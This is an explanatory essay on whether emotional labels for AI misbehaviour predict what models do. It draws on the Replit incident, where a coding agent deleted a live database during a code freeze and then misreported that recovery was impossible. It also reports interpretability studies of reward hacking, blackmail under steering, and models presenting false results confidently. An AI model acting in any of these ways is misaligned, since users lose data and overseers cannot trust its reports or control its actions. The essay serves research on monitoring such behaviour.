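# Do emotional descriptions of AI misbehaviour predict what a model will do next?

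## What it means to say an AI system panicked, and what prediction would require

People who write about AI misbehaviour often describe it in terms of human emotions. They might say that a coding agent, meaning a language model that can run commands as well as produce text, panicked when it deleted something it should have left alone, or that a model became desperate when it cheated on a test after failing it many times. Such a word, applied to a model's output or conduct, is an affective label. Philosophers disagree about whether these systems feel anything, but engineers can leave that open and ask the narrower question of whether the label helps predict what the model will do.

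### The Replit deletion

A widely reported case from July 2025 shows how people come to say that an AI system panicked. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where the user describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes the code. The Stack reported that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and by SaaStr's account he warned it eleven times in capital letters. The test and live versions of the app shared one database. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped it, deleting the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

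The word "panicked" comes from the agent's explanation after it had deleted the database. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin discovered the loss and asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission. The agent confirmed that it had and itemised the damage. Lemkin had it score the severity of what it had done (95 out of 100), then asked why, and one of its answers contained the phrase "panicked instead of thinking". Fortune also reports the panic as something the agent said when questioned, and adds the supposed trigger, database queries that came back empty.

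According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent gave a second explanation in the same screenshots, writing that it had assumed the command would be safe. An agent with that false belief would run the command whether or not it was panicking, so a reviewer who took this explanation seriously would investigate what the agent knew about the database, not its emotional state.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. On 19 July he posted that the rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, had worked after all, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gives a mundane explanation: the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he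 now knew, he would have challenged what the agent said about the database. The agent's claim that it panicked came from the same conversation and deserves at least as much suspicion, since nobody could check it by restoring the database.

In little more than a week, several retellings had turned an answer to a question into an event, a panic that came before the deletion and caused it. SFist (2025) ran a headline in which the agent panicked and then deleted the data. SaaStr wrote that the agent "panicked" on seeing empty queries and so executed destructive commands. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry in an international register of AI incidents, shows that the incident can be described without any emotion terms, though its AI-generated text wrongly calls the data loss permanent.

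Most of the evidence that would settle the matter is not public. The Stack noted that Lemkin posted screenshots, but not the exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Gil reported in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Masad promised a postmortem to establish what had happened. Without the full transcript of the run (the written record of a model's complete attempt at a task), outsiders can't tell whether anything in the agent's text looked like panic before the command went out. Replit's fix doesn't depend on the answer, because the agent, according to Replit's current documentation, cannot modify the live database.

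### Four things the word can refer to

"The model panicked" can mean at least four different things, and people switch between these meanings without noticing.

Saying that an AI system panicked can be a claim about the tone of its text. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) uses "emotional distress" this way, to mean explicit expressions of frustration, despair or self-deprecation in a model's responses. A second model scores each response from 0 to 10, with a mild apology near the bottom and incoherent breakdown at the top. When a different judge model re-scored 260 responses, 78% of the scores were within one point of the original. An advantage of this definition is that independent judges can more or less agree on tone. But tone describes only the text, and in the Replit case all the known emotional language comes from the agent's apologies after the damage.

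An emotional description can also be the model's account of itself, as "panicked instead of thinking" is. Such an account might report something inside the model, or it might be a guess. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts four requirements for such a report from earlier work by Lindsey. The report must be correct. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. That dependence must be internal to the model and not run through text the model has already produced. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. Nobody can show that the Replit answer meets any of these requirements, and the one about earlier text looks especially hard to meet. The agent presumably had the conversation and its own commands as input, and anyone reading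 them could have offered "panicked" as a plausible description without access to the model's internal states.

The description can also come from an observer, as in SFist's headline. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has a more careful example. In a passage on "agent panic", observers apply the word to stretches of a run and add that the model's reasoning got visibly worse during them, which at least ties the label to something a person could watch for. Observers' labels are prone to circularity, though. If someone calls an agent panicked *because* it deleted a database, the label already includes the deletion and so can't predict it.

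Finally, "panicked" can refer to a measured state inside the model. Of the four meanings, this is the most promising for prediction and needs the most explanation.

### How researchers measure a state inside a model

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in successive layers of computation, and it uses the last list to predict the next token. Patterns across thousands of activations often represent recognisable concepts, though single activations rarely do. A pattern that represents a concept is called a direction, or vector.

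The usual way to find one is subtraction. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, wanted a direction for "this task is going badly", which they named task badness. They had models write short stories about fifty everyday tasks, such as tuning a neglected piano or merging old code. In one set of stories the attempts fail in ways the character did not foresee. In the other the work advances. The instructions forbade emotion words and any outright statement of how the task was going, and none of the stories involved cheating. The researchers fed the stories back through the model, averaged the activations over each set, and took the difference:

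$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{badly}} - \bar{h}_{\text{well}}$$

Suppose a model had only three numbers per token, which average (4, 1, 2) for stories that go badly and (1, 1, 3) for stories that go well. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 0, −1). The middle number is 0 because it was the same in both sets.

A probe measures how strongly a direction is present at a given moment. The simplest probe multiplies the activations by the direction, number by number, and adds up the results. With the direction (3, 0, −1), a new passage with activations (2, 5, 0) scores 6 + 0 + 0 = 6, so it resembles the going-badly stories. A passage with activations (0, 5, 2) scores 0 + 0 − 2 = −2. Real probes use the same basic arithmetic, but they also rescale the result and clean the direction first. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, for example, removed patterns that also vary in neutral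 dialogue.

Researchers choose the name of a direction, so the name needs checking. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues told the model that its fix had failed the tests for the *N*th time and that the test run had taken *M* seconds. The probe reading rose with *N* until about ten failures, then levelled off. Raising *M* had no comparable effect, so the direction doesn't merely respond to large numbers. The test doesn't show that "task badness" is the best name for the direction, or that it represents only one thing.

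Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. The behaviour studied here is mostly reward hacking, which means passing a test or earning a score by cheating instead of doing the task. On ImpossibleBench, one of the benchmarks in *Breaking Bad*, the model gets a programming task whose tests contradict each other. No honest solution can pass, so a model that passes has tampered with the tests or written code to get around them. On one such task, the open model Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs, and subtracting a moderate amount of task badness reduced that to 39%. This kind of result is better evidence that the direction affects behaviour than a probe reading alone, which could rise along with the real cause without having any effect itself. However, the doses that worked were about ten times larger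 than the rise that occurs naturally before a hack.

AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random misbehaving run above a random well-behaved one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared 48 cheating runs of Qwen with 48 that did not cheat, using as the signal how much task badness had risen over the preceding turns (a turn is one step of the agent's work). The AUROC was 0.77, meaning that the cheating run would show the bigger rise in about three-quarters of random pairs. That is well above chance, but too low for an alarm to be trusted blindly. The rise was informative rather than the level itself, since 73% of the runs that never cheated at some point reached the level at which cheating runs cheated.

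Probes let researchers test whether the four senses of a label agree, and they agree only loosely. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected the answers of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B and tracked its tone, its answers to a mood questionnaire, its probe readings and its behaviour. All four moved towards distress, but not together. On impossible puzzles, the judge model rated the replies as highly frustrated while the frustration probe barely moved. After a final neutral turn, the model's questionnaire answers still indicated a bad mood, although its frustrated tone had gone.

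Asking a model to report its state also disturbs that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations, and read probes for the same states before and after the question. Even where ratings and probe readings were reliably linked, the state before the question accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the state after it. The question shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as far. These were models of modest size answering in single digits, so the result is weak evidence about an agent explaining a deletion in prose. Still, it gives no reason to expect that interviewing an agent will reveal its earlier state.

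A model may also fail to report a state that affects its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model with an artificially induced "pain" state that changed how it behaved. The researchers could read the state from the activations at the point where the answer formed, and could train the model to name it. Without that training, their questions drew out no more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

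### What would count as prediction

A label can describe an incident well and still be useless for predicting one. To predict an act, someone has to assign the label beforehand, and the Replit agent was said to have "panicked" only after it wiped the database. The nearest thing to an advance warning was a day-7 message, reported by Gil, in which the agent called itself "lazy and deceptive". A reader who took that message as a forecast might have expected more fabricated reports, but hardly a wiped database, and would not have chosen the word "panicked".

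The label also has to improve on the base rate, which is how often the act happens anyway. Base rates can vary widely between tasks. Qwen cheated in 97% of unsteered runs on one ImpossibleBench task and in 41% on another. Someone who always predicts cheating on the first task is right 97% of the time without any theory of the model, so an emotion word can improve accuracy there by at most three percentage points.

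When misbehaviour is rare, the problem is instead false alarms. Suppose an imaginary alarm catches 70% of misbehaving runs and goes off wrongly in 30% of good ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.77 allows. On 1,000 runs of the task where 41% of runs misbehave, it goes off 464 times and is right 287 times, or 62%. If only 1% of runs misbehave, the same alarm, with the same error rates, goes off 304 times and is right 7 times, or about 2%.

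The most demanding condition is that the label must help predict behaviour beyond what the plain facts already predict. An agent that has failed twenty times may well be more likely to cheat than one that has failed twice, but the failure count is enough to make that prediction. The label "desperate" adds something only if, among agents with the same number of failures, those given the label behave differently from the others.

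Jhaveri and colleagues ran something close to this test. They gave Gemma between zero and seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then an opportunity to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key. Gemma misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections. The researchers read the frustration and desperation probes on the reply just before each opportunity and adjusted for the number of rejections. A frustration reading one standard deviation higher still went with about 1.3 times the odds of misbehaviour, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 57%. The desperation probe predicted misbehaviour equally well, but the judge's score for frustrated *tone* did not reliably improve the prediction. The gain from the probes is small, and the researchers settled some of the statistical controls only during the analysis,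 so the result needs repeating. But the test has the right form, because it takes the reading before the act and accounts for the number of rejections.

How far ahead a forecast reaches also matters. Jhaveri and colleagues predicted the next step. Predicting the rest of a run is harder, and published results can make a signal look more useful for this than it is. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that cheating and honest runs of Qwen diverged about five turns before the hack, but they did so by aligning finished runs at the moment of the hack. This can't be done while monitoring a live run, because nobody yet knows when a hack will happen, or whether one will.

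Activations do not survive the end of a run. The next run starts from the same trained model and whatever text it receives, so a passing state in one run can affect the next only through that text. The model's general tendency to react in certain ways to certain situations does carry over, as does the set-up around it. On 20 July, two days after he reported the deletion, Lemkin posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze. Seconds later, he said, the agent broke another one. "Panicked" suggests a lapse under unusual pressure, and a reader who believed it might have expected the agent to behave better once the pressure was off. The platform's inability to enforce a freeze was the better predictor. This is a single case, but incident reviewers will recognise the pattern.

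The main views of emotional labels imply different results for such tests. One view is that the words name real internal states that drive behaviour. Its defenders speak of functional emotions, which are patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotion and produced by internal emotion concepts. They make no claim about whether the model feels anything. A rival view is that the words pick out the model's representation of its circumstances, such as having few options left or being watched, so "panicked" is a loose name for the model's situation. Others think the words require no inner state, because the model is playing a character who panics or composing a likely story after the fact, or because the observer is using a convenient shorthand. If the first view is right, altering an emotion direction while the situation stays fixed should change the model's behaviour in a way that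 altering a direction for the situation alone does not. If the label is only a story composed afterwards, tests should find no corresponding state before the model acts.

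## The view that emotion words name internal states that drive behaviour

The main evidence for functional emotions comes from *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew et al., April 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Anthropic, the company that makes it. The researchers found directions in the model's activations that represent particular emotions, and when they strengthened some of these directions, the model misbehaved more often. If that result holds generally, "the model was desperate" can describe a cause of the misbehaviour, which an engineer could measure before the model acts and alter to test its effect.

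### Why a text predictor would learn emotion concepts

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a lot of human writing, and feelings shape that writing. A frightened character runs or hides, and an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. A model that represents fear or anger can use those concepts to predict what people write and do, even across texts that have little else in common. Training on so much human writing therefore probably produces such concepts.

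Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, notes that the representations in Sonnet 4.5 arose at this first stage and not from safety training. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) offers similar evidence. Adding an emotion direction strengthened the intended emotion in all nine models, five of which had learned only to predict text. The smallest was GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is tiny by current standards. The reported figures measure how strongly the emotion registered in the activations, not whether the models behaved worse.

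Developers then train the model to answer as a helpful assistant. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) summarises one explanation of why the assistant would draw on concepts learned from novels and complaint letters, called the persona-selection account. On this account, a model learns to represent many characters, with their beliefs, tastes and temperaments, in order to predict text. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and makes the model favour it. The model still predicts what the Assistant would write next with the same concepts it uses for any other character. If people in stories cut corners when they run out of options, the Assistant may do so too, although nobody trained it to. Similarly, a model may answer in capital letters and exclamation marks when a user describes a dangerous plan, although developers don't typically train models to be emotionally expressive.

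Later assistant training changes the mix of emotional states. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model before and after this training and found that brooding, reflective and vulnerable states became stronger, while playful, exuberant and spiteful ones became weaker. The shift was much the same in neutral and dangerous scenarios, so the training seems to set something like a general temperament that carries over between runs, rather than a special response to crises.

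### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues assembled short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, with a set of stories for each, and recorded Claude's activations as it read them. They found each emotion's direction by subtraction, as with task badness. They took the average activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over the other emotions' stories.

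They then used principal component analysis to examine how the 171 directions differ from one another. This procedure finds the line along which a set of points spreads out most, then the line at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread. It uses no information about human feelings, yet an emotion's position on the first line correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant that emotion is, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Joy and contentment lie towards one end, and fear, sadness and anger towards the other. The second line corresponded more loosely to intensity, or arousal. Psychologists have long arranged human emotions by pleasantness and arousal.

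The directions probably detect more than emotional vocabulary. In one experiment that Williams describes, the researchers gave the model a sentence in which someone reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the activations moved along the pleasantness axis. The sentence contains no emotion word, so the model had to connect the number with what such a dose does to a person.

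So far this shows only that the model represents emotions, which a good reader of fiction would also have to do. The evidence that these representations drive behaviour comes from steering, which means strengthening or suppressing them and observing what the model does. Strengthening "loving" made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Strengthening "desperate" increased both reward hacking and blackmail. The blackmail test put the model in a simulated company, where it held incriminating information about a person who stood in the way of its goals. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% of runs to 72%, while steering the other way lowered it to 0%.

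The text of the scenario was the same throughout, so the difference must have come from inside the model. This is a large part of what the functional view predicts, but not all of it, because steering could also have changed how the model represented its circumstances, and Peiris argues that the emotion directions are stand-ins for that representation. Another reason for caution is that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that subtracting a desperation direction in Qwen reduced cheating less than subtracting task badness did.

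Strengthening "happy" reduced blackmail, but so did strengthening "sad". If unpleasant states in general drove blackmail, sadness should have increased it. The effect therefore depends on which unpleasant emotion is strengthened, so a reviewer who wrote "desperate" would forecast blackmail better than one who wrote "the model was in a bad state". This supports the functional view, since specific emotion words would help predict behaviour in a way that a vaguer word like "distress" could not.

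The other result fits this view less well. Strengthening "desperate" increased reward hacking while the model's text stayed composed. Weakening "calm" also increased it, but the text became agitated, with capitalised outbursts, broken-off sentences and open statements that the model meant to cheat. Peiris argues that if desperation were the cause, more of it should make the text look more desperate. That doesn't quite follow, since desperate people often keep their composure, and assistant training may teach a model to sound calm. But Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as patterns of both expression and behaviour, and a state that changes only the behaviour meets half of that definition. The result also means that a calm transcript gives an incident reviewer no evidence against desperation as an internal state driving the behaviour.

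### A concept for the passage, not a mood

"Desperate" normally suggests a condition that a person stays in for a while. The directions in Sonnet 4.5 instead follow whichever emotion is relevant to the passage the model is processing and the text it is about to produce, so the readings change as the passage does. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a persistent emotional state.

The directions also aren't specific to the Assistant. The model uses one set for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, whether the speaker is the user, the Assistant or a character in a story. A high reading for fear might mean that the user is frightened, or that the model expects the user's next message to be fearful. Williams concludes that the directions may be closer to beliefs about someone's emotional state than to emotions. For prediction, that distinction matters less than keeping track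 of whose emotion is represented. If a user writes that she will lose her job unless a program works by morning, a monitor that detects "desperate" without checking whose desperation it is could raise an alarm over an agent that is about to do honest work.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports an experiment that gives an idea of how quickly such a trace fades. Two small open models, versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B, replied to emotional messages, and a probe tried to recover the user's original emotion from the activations at successive points in the reply, up to 400 tokens in. The signal decayed, with anger and fear lasting longest and joy and surprise disappearing much sooner. The persistence of anger doesn't mean that the model stayed angry, because the probe recovered the *user's* emotion, and a reassuring reply to an angry message would naturally keep anger relevant for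 longer.

An agent could still show something that resembles a mood over a long run. Its failed attempts remain in the text it is working from, and a concept that fits twenty failures can become active again at every turn. The continuity would come from that text. If someone deleted the failures from it, or summarised them away, the functional view as Sofroniew and colleagues state it gives no reason to expect the desperation to survive. A statement like "the model was desperate" therefore needs to specify a time. A reading from turn 12 is evidence about turn 12 and perhaps the next few turns, so judging the model's state at turn 40 would require another reading.

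### What carries over to open models

Anthropic does not release its models' internals, so outsiders can't repeat Sofroniew and colleagues' work on Claude. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the first part on two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their code, so the team reconstructed the method from the published description. They reused the list of 171 emotions and had each model write nine stories about each emotion without naming it. Each model then read its own stories and the other model's.

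The arrangement by pleasantness reappeared. The highest correlation between the first principal component and human ratings was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, against 0.81 in Claude. These values are slightly inflated because they are the best from dozens of layers and two sets of stories. But every combination of model and story set peaked at 0.72 or higher, so the pattern is not a fluke.

The details varied much more. On the stories Gemma wrote, Gemma's correlation peaked at layer 16 of 42 and dropped from 0.83 to 0.14 one layer later, while Apertus's correlations were around 0.1 from layer 2 to layer 18 and above 0.7 from layer 22 onwards. Intensity reproduced less well. The second component correlated with it at 0.66 in Claude. In the open models, that correlation never exceeded 0.21 on the stories Apertus wrote, though it rose above 0.4 in both on the stories Gemma wrote. An engineer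 who reused a probe in another model, or at the next layer, could easily end up measuring very little.

Van der Ben and colleagues reproduced the geometry but did not test behaviour. They neither steered the models, which they list as future work, nor gave them an opportunity to misbehave. The geometry is the part a sceptic can most easily accept. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, points out that human text already contains a rich structure of relations among fear, anger, joy and shame. A model that compresses the text may inherit this structure without having anything like emotions of its own. A geometry that separates joy from fear would be just as likely to appear in a model that only uses emotion concepts to understand stories as in one whose emotion concepts drive its behaviour.

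Other researchers' steering experiments on open models partly support the causal claim. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Qwen3-8B and adjusted three qualities inside the model: pleasantness, intensity and the sense of being in control. The agent produced workable plans considerably more often with a strong sense of control than with a weak one. Low pleasantness and a weak sense of control made it more likely to throw out a plan and start again. When the researchers steered with randomly chosen features as a check, performance varied about 71% less. That check used logic questions, not agent tasks, so it supports the agent findings only indirectly. Still, the effects on the agent appeared in ordinary work, without a blackmail scenario.

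Emotion steering may change behaviour simply by making some words more likely. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), steering along dimensions of pleasantness and intensity changed how often models refused requests and how often they agreed with users, while steering in random directions had little effect. The proposed explanation is that words that open a refusal, such as "can't", lie in a different region of this space from words that open a helpful answer, such as "here". Steering would make one group of words more likely, and the rest of the answer would follow from its opening. This may account for much of the effect on refusal. It's harder to see how it would explain blackmail, where the model has to identify a piece of information, work out how to use it and act on it, but nobody seems to have run the same check there.

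### The objection from affective neuroscience

Goldenberg and Gross, both psychologists, think the term "functional emotions" claims too much. In their account, emotions have two functions, which are to interpret a situation, so that the same event frightens one person and excites another, and to reorganise how the whole system operates in response. When a person is frightened, their attention narrows to the threat, they decide faster, their memory favours whatever is emotionally charged, and their body prepares to flee. These changes are part of the fear and last as long as it does.

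They give the model some credit for interpretation, because it picks up the emotional significance of a conversation, but they are suspicious of its neat directions for emotions. They cite a meta-analysis by Lindquist and colleagues, which pooled hundreds of brain-imaging studies and found that distinct emotions did not consistently and specifically activate distinct brain regions. Later work found that the brain's representations of emotion are widely distributed and vary between people and between occasions. Since a human brain seems to assemble fear afresh each time, a single consistent direction for fear looks to them like a representation of what the word means.

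This part of the objection is weaker than it appears. A direction is a pattern spread over thousands of activations, so finding one is compatible with emotions having no special location. It is also an average over many stories, so it will look consistent even if the individual cases differ, and it can't show how much they differ. The layer-by-layer results from Apertus and Gemma suggest that these representations are less uniform than the term "emotion vector" implies.

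Goldenberg and Gross's point about reorganisation is stronger. A language model performs the same sequence of computations for every token, whatever the text is about. In their view, an emotion direction influences the output as any other feature of the context does, without narrowing attention, speeding up decisions or lastingly changing motivation. They conclude that the Anthropic researchers have described a system that represents emotional concepts, which "is not nothing" but falls short of functional emotion.

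However, no one has looked for most of these changes. Williams reviewed the Anthropic study and two others that claim to find functional analogues of feeling, and none of the three tested whether the supposed states bias attention, memory or judgement. The fixed sequence of computations doesn't rule out such changes either. Language models have a mechanism, also called attention, that determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. This depends on the model's activations, so an emotion direction could in principle narrow attention to fewer tokens. It is plausible that these models undergo no such reorganisation, but this has not been established.

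### Is a causal role enough for prediction?

The functional reply is that a forecaster needs a state with a known effect on behaviour, whether or not it resembles anything in a brain. Sofroniew and colleagues make this argument themselves, writing that for understanding the model's behaviour, the distinction between representing emotions and feeling them as people do "may not be important". If raising a direction increases the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, the direction matters to anyone who wants to prevent blackmail.

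Goldenberg and Gross are closer to Anthropic than this suggests, because they do not require a biological substrate or conscious feeling. They would attribute fear to a crowd if its attention narrowed and its decisions sped up. They disagree with Anthropic about how broad a state's causal role must be before the state is given an emotion's name. Zare similarly argues that the steering results are strong evidence that the model uses these representations, but don't show the coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act that characterise an emotion.

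The narrow role is enough for a monitor that watches one direction and warns of one kind of act, and the monitor would work just as well if engineers called the direction "number 47". But when people forecast from a word like "desperate" or "angry", they apply what they already know about how desperate or angry people behave to cases that nobody has measured. This works only if the model's states produce the same sort of behaviour in new situations as the human states do, even if the two differ in other ways. The psychologists' objection therefore matters for forecasts that rely on the emotion word.

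Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* They used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because of heavy penalties. The other two pay $50 a draw and make money in the long run. In an earlier human study, people in a happy mood improved sharply in the early rounds, while sad people improved more gradually. Ho and colleagues had each model imagine a scene that would evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion, and then play.

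On average, the induced emotions made no significant difference. Anger changed behaviour in some cases, but in different directions. In one simple agent set-up, it made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a single deck about eleven rounds earlier, but made OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b settle later. In another, GPT-oss-20b recovered less well from a bad start when "angry" than when neutral, while this effect was weak or absent in the other models. Predictions based on how anger affects people would have been right about some of these agents' choices, but only by chance.

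The researchers tested small models and induced the emotion with a scene in the prompt, not by steering. They checked it by asking the models to rate the emotion, but did not read the activations during the game. If emotion representations follow the current passage, the imagined scene may have stopped mattering once the model was reading about cards and penalties. In that case, we learn from the null result that moods don't last in these models, but not what an active state would do. Even so, an incident reviewer who writes "angry" usually has the same kind of evidence, an emotional passage earlier in the text, and the experiment suggests that such a passage is a poor guide to later decisions.

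Evidence on motivation is thinner. In a study that Williams reviews, Ren and colleagues gave models a function that ends the conversation. Models called it more often in conversations they tended to rate as making them less happy. This is the closest behaviour found so far to avoiding an unpleasant state, one of the motivational effects the psychologists would look for. The link was strong in some models and weak in others. Williams also offers a more mundane explanation. Models learn that some topics are inappropriate, which could lead them both to leave such conversations and to rate them as sad. Ren and colleagues did not steer the state they had found, so they could not separate the two explanations.

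Even the narrow causal role needs a further check before it supports forecasts about ordinary runs, because steering can push a state far beyond the strength it reaches on its own, as it did with task badness in Qwen. Williams mentions an example from Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction for a model's preferences between tasks. Strengthening it could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have turned down, but removing it entirely hardly changed the model's ordinary choices. A desperation direction could likewise produce blackmail when artificially strengthened but contribute little in ordinary runs. Jhaveri and colleagues predicted misbehaviour slightly better by reading Gemma's desperation before each opportunity to misbehave, which suggests that natural variation carries some information, though far less than a jump from 22% to 72% would lead one to expect.

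## The view that emotion words name the situation the model is in

Desperate characters are usually in desperate situations, so a direction built from stories about them will pick up what those situations have in common, such as running out of options, along with anything it picks up about how the characters feel. Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, argued in April 2026 that the situation may drive the model's behaviour. On her account, the model represents its circumstances, and emotion directions capture part of that representation because people describe circumstances in emotional language.

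The circumstances she has in mind include how tight the constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching, how many actions are available and whether their consequences can be undone. The model then continues the way its training text typically does in such circumstances. For example, an agent running out of options takes extreme measures. An agent with a clear path and the right tools acts decisively and may overstep its instructions, while one that has already broken a rule in a monitored environment covers it up. Task badness, the direction for a task that is going badly, would count as a representation of such circumstances.

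If Peiris is right, emotion words could still help with prediction, but forecasts based on "desperate" would succeed only when desperation coincides with running out of options. A monitor that tracked only emotion directions could miss some of the most dangerous behaviour.

Most published results fit both views, because on either one emotion directions should exist, respond to emotional passages and change behaviour when researchers steer with them. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledged that details of the settings in their stories might partly confound the directions. Peiris thinks this understates the problem, because any method that starts from human emotion words will find whatever correlates with those words. More varied stories would average out incidental details, such as a kitchen or courtroom setting, but not whatever makes a situation desperate.

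### How a probe can miss part of a representation

Suppose a model represented its circumstances with only two numbers, the first for how few options it has left and the second for how much it has to hide. In stories about desperation, characters have fewer options than in the comparison stories, but about as much to hide. Subtracting the averages and rescaling gives a desperation direction of (1, 0). The probe readings for three possible states are:

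$$(3,0)\cdot(1,0)=3 \qquad (0,4)\cdot(1,0)=0 \qquad (3,4)\cdot(1,0)=3$$

In the first state, the agent is stuck and has nothing to hide. In the second, it has found a forbidden way forward and is hiding what it did. In the third, it is both stuck and hiding something. Anything at right angles to the probe's direction doesn't affect the reading, so the second state reads 0, the same as when nothing is going on, even though the model represents the agent's circumstances strongly. For the same reason, the third state gets the same reading as the first.

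A large model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so 171 emotion directions leave most of the space uncovered, although adding more directions would cover more of it. Peiris worries that the uncovered part includes what matters for misbehaviour, which the geometry allows but does not prove.

Steering can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the second number now stands for an agitated tone, and the desperation direction is (0.6, 0.8), a mixture of few options and agitation. Adding five units of it moves the model by (3, 4). If only the first number drives cheating, cheating will increase, and an engineer may conclude that desperation caused it. Moving the model by (3, 0) would have had the same effect on cheating without changing its tone, so the engineer has steered with what Peiris calls a proxy.

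### Desperation during repeated failure

Peiris draws most of her evidence from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In one group of episodes, Anthropic found that the desperation reading rose as the model kept failing a test, then dropped when it hacked the test. On the functional view, desperation makes the model more likely to hack the test and subsides once the hack has worked. On Peiris's view, the reading drops because the model is no longer stuck, and both the desperation and the hack result from the situation. Both views predict the same rise and fall, so this finding doesn't favour either.

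One of the two examples that Anthropic describes at length didn't end in cheating. The model had a simple question to answer, but the tool it used to run commands returned no output. Its frustration reading peaked within roughly the first dozen commands. Its desperation reading rose more gradually over 847 attempts, as the model tried to get the output through file names, network ports and DNS queries (the lookups that turn web addresses into numbers). It wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate". In the end it apologised for being unable to answer.

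Someone who predicted a hack from the desperation reading would have been wrong about this run. So would someone who predicted it from "few options left", which was at least as true at attempt 800 as at attempt 20. A forecaster would also need to know whether the model had a way to cheat. This model could have made up an answer, but it had no test to tamper with. Peiris's approach can account for this, because the available actions are part of the situation, but the forecaster has to describe the situation in more detail than "desperate" or "stuck".

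### The unprovable proof

In the other example, Mythos Preview tried to prove an algebraic inequality that had no proof. It quickly noted that the problem was underspecified, but made a genuine attempt anyway. The desperation reading rose steadily and stayed high after the model said it was giving up, because it went on trying, writing "ugh" and "I'm stuck". The reading dropped when the model decided to set the free variables to zero and prove only that trivial case. The model reworked this approach 56 times, and desperation spiked again when it briefly doubted that the approach would succeed. The readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

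Peiris thinks the last step does not fit the functional view, since the model had achieved nothing to be satisfied about. She takes each change in the readings to mark a change in the model's situation. The model is first an agent with narrowing options, then one committed to a path, then one whose path is under threat, and finally one presenting finished work. In human writing, presenting finished work goes with satisfaction whether or not the work is any good.

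This argument is weaker than it looks, because emotions depend on what a person believes, not on what is true, and people are often satisfied with wrong proofs until someone finds the mistake. The episode counts against the functional view only if the model represented the proof as wrong while the satisfaction reading rose. That is possible, since the model itself had replaced its variables with zeros, but Anthropic published no reading that would show whether it happened.

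A later case shows that a model can represent its own confident statement as false. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described a session in which an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model told the user that the second of its two strategies "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no means of running anything. Researchers examined the activations with a natural language autoencoder, which translates them into short descriptions. The description at the words "wins decisively" labelled the passage as invented. If the same tool gave a similar result for the unprovable proof, Peiris's argument would be much stronger.

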